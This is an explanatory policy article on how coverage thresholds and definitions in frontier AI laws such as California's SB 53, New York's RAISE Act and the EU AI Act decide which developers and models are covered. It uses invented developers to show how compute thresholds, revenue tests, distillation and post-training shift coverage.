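# Coverage thresholds and definitions in frontier AI bills: who is covered, who is let out, and how to weigh the changes

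## What is a coverage provision, and why can a small edit to one matter so much?

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. California enacted one in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amendment to it the following March, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since approved a similar bill, members of Congress have drafted federal ones, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules.

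These laws mostly agree on what developers should do. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine state, international and industry frameworks, with analysis through June 2026. It found that all nine include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The frameworks differ on whom and what those measures cover.

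A coverage provision is a clause that decides which developers, models or events a law's duties apply to. It is often one line in a list of definitions, and sometimes a single number. Changing that number can exempt a company from every duty in the law without changing the wording of the duties. Counting the companies exempted is fairly easy, but the count can mislead because their share of the risk may differ from their share of firms.

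### The parts of a frontier AI law

For example, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, begins by defining its terms. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained one or begun to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats these definitions almost word for word.

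The duties then apply to the developers who meet the definitions. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Only they must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

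The penalty clause in SB 53 is also a coverage provision. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that clause. So a reader who wants to know whom a law binds has to check the definitions, then who each duty applies to, then who can be penalized.

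### Foundation models, training compute and distillation

A *foundation model* is a model that can serve many purposes. SB 53 requires three features: training on a broad data set, a design for general output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in much the same way but adds self-supervised learning, in which the model learns from raw data without human labels. A system built for one narrow job is not a foundation model, however much computing power its training used.

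*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. These laws set their thresholds as powers of ten, so a small change in the exponent changes the threshold a lot. For example, 10^26 is ten times 10^25. Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

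FLOP measures a total number of operations, not a speed, though even specialists confuse the two. CSIS describes FLOPs as operations *per second*, and so does the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 operations per second takes a million seconds, about twelve days, to reach 10^26. A cluster a tenth as fast takes about four months, but the resulting model is just as much a frontier model.

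*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability for far less compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June, defines it as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

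### Four invented developers and a short invented bill

Real companies change every quarter and seldom publish their training compute. Four invented ones make the effect of a clause easier to see.

| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 operations | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| B | 2×10^26 operations, in a run costing $300 million | $5 million | $1.5 billion |
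| C | 6×10^25 operations | $700 million | $600 million |
| D | 5×10^24 operations for each of several models, all distilled from another firm's frontier model; each cost over $5 million, and together they cost $120 million | $200 million | $400 million |

A is an established leader. B is a well-funded lab with almost nothing to sell yet. C is a solid business somewhat behind the frontier, and D builds cheap, capable models from another company's expensive one.

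Now suppose a legislature is considering this bill:

> **Section 1.** A "covered developer" is a person who has trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations.
>
> **Section 2.** A covered developer shall publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent auditor every year.
>
> **Section 3.** The attorney general may seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of section 2.

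Developers A and B are covered, while C and D are not. An amendment then changes "10^26" in section 1 to "3×10^26". Sections 2 and 3 stay the same, and a news story listing the bill's duties would still be accurate. But B, at 2×10^26, is no longer covered, so it no longer has to provide a framework, incident reports or an audit.

A different amendment might leave section 1 alone and strike the audit from section 2. That change is far more visible because it removes a whole duty, but A and B would both still publish frameworks and report incidents. Which amendment reduces safety more depends on how much of the danger comes from B and how much good an audit does, and the bill states neither.

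California legislators made both kinds of edit to SB 53. The Assembly committee's list of changes that had narrowed the bill by September 2025 includes removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030. It also includes raising the revenue threshold for large frontier developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

### Share of firms and share of risk

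The amendment that exempts B leaves out one of two covered developers, but not necessarily half the risk. B's *risk share*, the fraction of the total risk addressed by the law that comes from B, might be 5 percent or 60 percent, depending on what B's model can do, who can access it and how careful B is.

The gap can be wide in either direction. Suppose there are fifty developers of foundation models and a threshold exempts 45 of them, or 90 percent. If each exempt firm carries 0.1 percent of the risk, the exemption covers 4.5 percent of the risk, and the threshold looks well chosen. If one of the 45 is instead a firm like B, with 20 percent of the risk, the exempt share rises to 24.4 percent. The bill exempts 90 percent of developers in both cases, so supporters can cite that figure as reassurance and opponents as a warning, but it says very little about whether the threshold is a good one.

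There is some reason to think small firms can matter a great deal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request after a veto of an earlier bill, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small entities can build hugely influential and potentially risky models. It adds that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look fairly small by headcount. DeepSeek's case shows that a company's influence is not closely tied to its size, but it does not show how much risk small firms carry as a group, which nobody has measured. The California Legislature left the question open in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require more legislation.

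### Model tests, company tests and harm definitions

Coverage provisions come in three kinds, and an edit to each lets out something different.

A *model test* depends on a model's training compute, its score on some evaluation, or whether it was distilled from a stronger model. Raising the threshold in a model test exempts particular models, and a developer is exempt only if none of its models meets the new threshold. When B trains a model with training compute above 3×10^26, the invented bill covers B again.

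A *company test* measures a developer's size in money. SB 53 uses revenue. The RAISE Act of June 2025 used compute cost, the market price of the computing power for a model's final training run. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a federal proposal of July 2026 with a base tier at 10^26 operations and higher tiers that depend on a developer's AI spending over the preceding 36 months. The bill text, Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts money paid for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The choice of measure matters a great deal for B, which has revenue of $5 million and AI spending of $1.5 billion. If a company does not meet a company test, all its models are exempt, including the strongest.

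Tests like this are common in other fields. US labor law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain recordkeeping, and the Federal Reserve gives closer scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

Changing a *harm definition* can narrow a bill's duties while leaving every company covered. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The RAISE Act of June 2025 started at 100. Under the higher threshold, a developer could comply without planning for a foreseeable accident that caused 60 deaths and modest property damage.

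Legislators have other ways to draw the boundary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, recommend outright carve-outs for favored groups, tiers with lighter duties, and procedures for developers to apply for exemptions. They think people too often argue about where to set a threshold when one of these would solve the problem with less unintended harm. The June 2025 RAISE Act had such a carve-out for accredited universities engaged in academic research.

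Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for danger because a developer has to know whether the law applies to it, preferably before it starts training, and someone other than the developer has to be able to check. Both are easier with compute than with a judgment about whether a model is dangerous. California's law includes similar considerations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the three definitions of who and what SB 53 covers. It must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is and whether outsiders can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, describes which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape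 California's handling of AI risk for years.

### "And" and "or"

Most definitions combine several tests, and whether they are joined by "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers in them. Adding a test with "and" can narrow a law, because developers who pass the existing test must now pass the new one too. Adding a test with "or" can widen it, because developers who fail the existing test are now covered if they pass the new one. In either case, the new test may turn out not to change who is covered.

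Here is what different versions of section 1 do to the four developers.

| Test in section 1 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | covered | covered | exempt | exempt |
| More than 3×10^26 operations | covered | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| More than 10^25 operations | covered | covered | covered | exempt |
| More than 10^26 operations **and** revenue above $500 million | covered | exempt | exempt | exempt |
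| More than 10^26 operations **or** revenue above $500 million | covered | covered | covered | exempt |
| More than 10^26 operations, **or** distillation from a model above that line at a cost of over $5 million | covered | covered | exempt | covered |

The version with 3×10^26 operations and the version with "and revenue" give the same result today, but that would change when B trains its next, larger model. The first version would then cover B again, while the second would keep it exempt, whatever it trains, until its revenue passes $500 million.

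California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, went through this same change from "or" to "and". The Institute for Law & AI traces it in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to cover later models that reached the same ability with less compute. The final version dropped that test and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million.

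The new condition exempted nobody at the time, because any run of that size cost more than $100 million. Its effect would have come later, as computing power got cheaper. At the price B paid, a run of 10^26 operations costs $150 million. If that price halved, the same run would cost $75 million and the law would no longer cover it, without any further vote.

Real bills often have two complications. First, the rule reverses inside an exemption: if a law does not apply to universities, adding "or small businesses" to that sentence exempts more developers. Second, conditions can be nested inside other conditions. In the RAISE Act of June 2025, a frontier model was either a model above both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model *and* had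 spent over $100 million in total on compute for training them. If the model D distilled from was above both thresholds, each of its models counts as a frontier model through the "or", and D's $120 million total satisfies the "and". D was therefore a large developer, even though each of its models used a twentieth of 10^26 operations.

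## Why do these laws count training compute, and where did 10^25 and 10^26 come from?

Almost every frontier AI law starts with training compute, although legislators worry about what a model can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the most thorough defense of using compute. They think it is a poor measure of danger but the best measure available for one purpose, which is picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

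### Why compute works as a first filter

The case for counting training compute rests on *scaling laws*, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. People also rely more on capable models, so a failure does more damage.

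Each step in that chain holds only approximately. Error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows, but a specific ability can appear abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3, where early versions scored close to zero and performance jumped at around 2×10^22 operations. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler accept these limits and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

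The advantages of compute are mostly practical. A developer can estimate it from its plans before training starts, which is useful because some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, make sense during training. A capability test would come too late because it needs a finished model. Outsiders can also check compute. A cloud company, for example, knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or designs.

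Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer might tune a model to score below the cutoff on a particular test without making it much less capable, whereas cutting compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Better methods and distillation make compute easier to game. Compute also costs money, so a high enough threshold leaves out university labs and small startups without anyone measuring their size.

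Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only to decide who must notify a regulator, test a model and assess its risks. They would then use the results of that work to decide which safeguards the model needs. They argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. US environmental regulators similarly do a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also propose using compute as an initial filter and measured capabilities as the main trigger for extra safety measures. In principle they would rather use direct estimates of risk, but they consider those still too unreliable.

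SB 53 fits this advice fairly well. A developer that crosses 10^26 must report and disclose. Large developers must also write a safety framework, but they choose most of the safeguards in it. A law that banned the release of every model above 10^26 would be much harder to defend on Heim and Koessler's argument, because it would use compute to decide which models are too dangerous to release, rather than which ones need a closer look.

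### Estimating a model's training compute

For a language model, the standard estimate is:

> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a *token* is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

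Take a model with 405 billion parameters, like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

> 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The same model would have crossed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens and would need about 41 trillion to cross 10^26. The developer chooses both inputs when it plans the run, so it usually knows long in advance whether the model will cross a threshold. The estimate is approximate, but an error of 10 or 20 percent matters only for models close to a threshold.

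An outsider who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach, and their running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 in a week would take about 530,000 A100s.

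Both methods leave open which parts of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the long initial run on a large dataset. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent more compute, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. SB 53 also counts the developer's later training, and the recitals of the EU AI Act suggest including the compute used to generate synthetic training data as well. The broader count looks better now than it did in 2024, because reinforcement learning after pre-training has since become a much larger part of total training compute.

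### What 10^26 operations cost

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, converts the thresholds into dollar costs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumes that training uses Nvidia H100 chips with a top speed of about 2×10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, that it reaches 40 percent of that speed, and that each chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

- Each chip does 8×10^14 useful operations per second, or 2.88×10^18 per hour.
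- A run of 10^26 operations takes about 34.7 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, that comes to about $69 million.

Clark then adds 50% for bugs and failed runs, bringing the total for 10^26 operations to $104 million. For 10^25 operations, the cost is $7 million before that addition and $10 million after it. Heim and Koessler get almost the same base figures at $1.80 an hour.

These estimates use 2024 prices and are sensitive to their assumptions. Clark's estimate for older A100 chips is $119 million before any allowance for failures. The H100 runs about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which would roughly double the cost of the H100 run. The estimates also leave out salaries and earlier experiments. That may partly explain why the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, puts the cost of a 10^25 run higher, at tens of millions of euros.

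These details could decide whether a law with a cost condition applied. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats every run of 10^26 operations as costing more, at the time, than the $100 million floor in SB 1047. This is true on Clark's H100 figures only if the allowance for failures is included. However, Clark assumed a bulk discount, and the bill used average cloud prices, which would probably be higher.

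### How 10^26 entered American law

The 10^26 figure appeared in a policy paper before it appeared in any of these laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) discussed how a regulator might define the models that needed oversight. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In an appendix, they described a simple option, a compute threshold at "for example" 10^26 operations, but said they had no definite recommendation. They also suggested exempting everything below about that level, so that small and academic developers would know they were exempt. A footnote put the cost of a training run of that size at nearly $100 million or more.

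Less than four months later, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first compute threshold to take effect. Companies had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. They also had to describe how they protected those models from theft and share the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The paper is a plausible source for the number because the two match, but the order does not explain the choice.

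The order's drafters meant 10^26 as a placeholder. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, the order's main definition described a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The Commerce Department was supposed to turn this description into technical conditions and keep them up to date, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until it did so. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

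By then California legislators had already used 10^26 in SB 1047. They used it again in SB 53, with the same phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and legislators in New York and Illinois then used it too. So a temporary threshold that one federal department could have replaced became a statutory definition in three states.

The states did not copy the order's other threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biology tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10^26 would miss them. They are unsure that a lower threshold would solve the problem, because data quality seems to matter more than compute for these tools and a low threshold could cover many labs. The state laws do not cover narrow biology tools, since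 these are not foundation models.

California legislators' reasons for liking 10^26 are better documented. State senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, called it a clear way to leave out models that testing had shown could not cause critical harm (O'Brien 2024, *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Associated Press). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that 10^26 is about five times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The threshold was therefore just above the largest models of the day and would apply to the next generation.

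### Why the EU chose a lower number

European legislators wanted to include the leading models already on the market. The European Commission says the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed it. Outside estimates also put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it.

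The tenfold gap reflects different goals, not a disagreement about how much compute makes a model dangerous. US policymakers set 10^26 to get early notice of models more powerful than any then in use, while EU policymakers set 10^25 to oversee the most powerful models already in use and any that came next.

### A presumption in Europe, a definition in the states

The two numbers also have different legal effects. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (the European Commission's official text as of July 27, 2026), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is *presumed* to have such capabilities, so it counts as a systemic-risk model unless its developer shows otherwise.

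According to Heim and Koessler, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 require the developer to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and its number of users.

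California and New York have nothing like this. In both states, whether a foundation model counts as a frontier model depends only on whether its training used more than 10^26 operations.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Effect of crossing it | the model is presumed to pose systemic risk | the model is a frontier model |
| Can a developer get a model above it released? | yes, with evidence about its capabilities | no |
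| Can a regulator bring in a model below it? | yes, by designation | no |

The four invented developers show the difference, assuming they all offer their models in both places. C, at 6×10^25 operations, is not covered by the state laws but falls under the EU presumption. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so C could try to show that its model is well behind them, and this should get easier as A's models improve. D's distilled models, at 5×10^24, are below both thresholds, but the Commission could designate one of them. B, at 2×10^26, is a frontier developer in California even if its model is found harmless in every test.

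The EU's approach is closer to what Heim and Koessler recommend, since a crude filter will catch some harmless models and their developers need a way to get them exempted. It also takes more work to run. Someone has to assemble and judge the evidence, and a developer may not know for some time whether the heavier duties will still apply. A fixed definition leaves much less to argue about, but any mistake in the number remains until somebody changes it.

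The EU also has a 10^23 figure, which is easy to confuse with the biology threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives it as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Passing 10^23 does not make a model a systemic risk.

### Does either number have a technical basis?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that none of the policies explained why the number should be 10^25 or 10^26 and not something larger or smaller. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was also one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, though that paper states that being listed did not mean endorsing every claim in it.

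This criticism has held up. Wiener and the Commission both explained their thresholds by reference to the models of the time, and neither identified a danger that begins at 10^25 or 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from August 2026, still finds no strong technical basis for the definitions. Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) argues that "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. Because 10^26 is not a safety limit, an amendment that moves a bill away from it does not by itself make the bill unsafe. The effect of the amendment depends on which models lie between the old number and the new one.

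Hooker also argues that compute is a bad guide to risk at any level. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to leak more of their training data, but these problems appear far below 10^25. Small models also often outperform bigger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion.

Hooker's examples are weaker evidence against a compute filter than they first appear. Toxic text and privacy leaks are real harms, but the state laws address mass-casualty events. The comparison of Aya with BLOOM is about parameters, but compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. The two models also came from different developers using different methods, whereas Heim and Koessler claim only that more compute helps when the methods stay the same. Hooker's examples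 show that methods improve quickly, so a fixed threshold will correspond to a different level of capability after a few years. Heim and Koessler agree and want regulators to update it.

Other objections concern the burden on developers. O'Brien quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what happens if curing cancer takes a model trained with 10^26 operations. But a duty to report does not stop anyone from training that model, so the objection applies only to duties heavy enough to deter developers from training it. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for SB 1047. He concedes in the same story that the thresholds do not capture exactly what their supporters want, but he thinks that is a poor reason to do nothing.

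Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold set at a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. The percentile would keep the category small as models grow, but it would remove some of the early certainty that makes compute attractive, because a developer planning a run in January could not know where its model would rank by December. Using the previous year's models would mostly fix this, but the threshold would always be a year behind.

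## How can a dangerous model fall below a compute threshold?

A compute threshold works as a filter only if most dangerous models are above it. A dangerous model can end up below 10^26 operations when developers find more efficient methods, train it on the outputs of stronger models, let it compute for longer before it answers, or build on a model that another company trained. These are ordinary engineering practices, and developers mostly use them to save money or improve a product, not to avoid the law.

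### Better methods and data

The training compute needed for a given ability falls every year as developers improve their algorithms and data. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until the same ability takes a tenth of the compute is:

> years = log 10 ÷ log r

With *r* = 3, that is about 2.1 years. An ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2026 would take 10^25 in early 2028.

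Threefold is at the low end of current estimates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. An older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that the required compute halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

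| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | low end of Ho's range | 3.3 years |
| 2.7-fold | estimate from models of 2012 to 2023 | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | high end of Ho's range | 7 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months |

Based on Ho's best guess, developer C could match A's current model in about eleven months without buying more compute, and D could do it in two years.

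Ho doesn't put much trust in these numbers. The error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and one critic has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers found. MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights, but its approach fits the problem, because a threshold starts to fail once a single developer gets a dangerous ability with little compute, even if the average developer needs much more.

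The compute needed for the same ability also varies widely between developers at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found gaps of up to 61-fold. At that extreme, one developer would need 10^26 operations to match what another achieves with about 2×10^24. The same study found that progress at the frontier came mainly from more compute, while the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. This would fit a pattern in which leaders use a lot of compute to reach an ability first and others reach it later with much less.

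There is some evidence that compute remains a better guide to capability than this suggests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked the estimates against later models. The estimates held up well on four of six tasks, but in mathematical reasoning the best attainable score rose steadily over time. This would matter for these laws if dangerous abilities such as hacking behaved more like mathematics than like the four stable tasks.

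A recent model can match or outperform older ones that used far more training compute. In a May 2026 table of models, Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 5.8×10^24 operations, about a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Grok 4, which xAI released six months before Kimi K2.5, scores 147 and used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, based on a speculative estimate of 5×10^26 operations.

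*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report, gives enough detail to do the sum directly. The larger model, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens:

> 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is less than a tenth of the American threshold and 3 percent below the European threshold of 10^25. The EU also counts later training, which could take the total over its threshold. DeepSeek estimates that the model is three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning.

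### Distillation and other reuse

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model has already learned many of the patterns that a new model would otherwise have to learn from raw data. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3 percent of the training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects cases with savings from 60 percent to fiftyfold and uses roughly tenfold as a working figure. Ho thinks better data, including data that other models generate, explains much of the measured progress in efficiency, so multiplying the distillation savings by the efficiency estimates would count some of the gain twice.

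Companies with little compute have a strong reason to distill. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a company that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student below the threshold. California's law partly covers this case. Training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model, so it still has company-level duties. But the student is not a frontier model, so the company need not publish a transparency report for it. The law does not cover D, which distills from another firm's model and has never trained a frontier model.

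They propose two fixes. One covers a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which is close to an approach New York legislators took in 2025 and later dropped. The other lowers the threshold tenfold for any model built this way, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first fix requires proof of which teacher a developer used, which the developer may want to hide. Under the second, proof of reuse is enough, but reuse is now routine. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into V4. A legislature would have to decide whether combining a company's own models in this way should count.

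Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training those. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this uses 20 to 76 percent less compute than training from scratch. For enlarged models in the United States, they suggest a threshold of 5×10^25 operations, or 2×10^25 to be cautious.

### Computation at the time of use

A model can do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. The compute this uses, called *inference compute*, comes after training, and neither the American thresholds nor the European one counts it.

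Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where they continue much further. They propose converting the extra inference compute into equivalent training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses a thousand times the normal inference compute would count as one trained with about 10^26.

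For example, pre-training DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, took about 2.5×10^24 operations by the same formula, roughly a quarter of V4-Pro's total. With a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning, though it still trails on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

The conversion would be hard to write into law because a developer knows its training compute before release, but a user who has downloaded a model decides how long to run it. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that many companies would exploit this route, because heavy inference makes every request expensive. That argument works well for consumer products but is weaker for attackers, who may need only one success. It also weakens as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops five- to tenfold a year.

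### Fine-tuning, and whose operations count

If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later adds 1.5×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05×10^26. A rule that counted only the first run would not cover the model. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also counts the developer's later training, so the model becomes a frontier model.

This rule has become more important as developers have shifted work to post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6×10^25 operations, below the American threshold even though it was OpenAI's flagship in August 2025. The Chinese company Z.ai attributes every gain in its GLM-5.3 model to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*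 (2026). Counting post-training operations helps, but it does not fully capture their effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while usually using around 1 percent of the original training compute.

The harder case is a second company that modifies the first one's model. California defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If the first company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and the second adds 1.5×10^25, the finished model has passed 10^26. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used that much computing power itself. That reading is open to dispute, since the count includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out.

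Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the new provider's obligations cover only the modification, and that the one-third rule does not apply to the original provider, whose later work remains part of the same model. According to Freshfields, a modifier that cannot estimate the original compute uses a threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

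Europe's one-third threshold is high. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3×10^25 operations, more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They derive this from a scaling law in which 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's error by 2 percent, about the smallest change that can be distinguished from noise. In the example above, the added 1.5×10^25 operations are 17 percent of the original compute, so they would count under this rule but would not make an outside company a provider in Europe.

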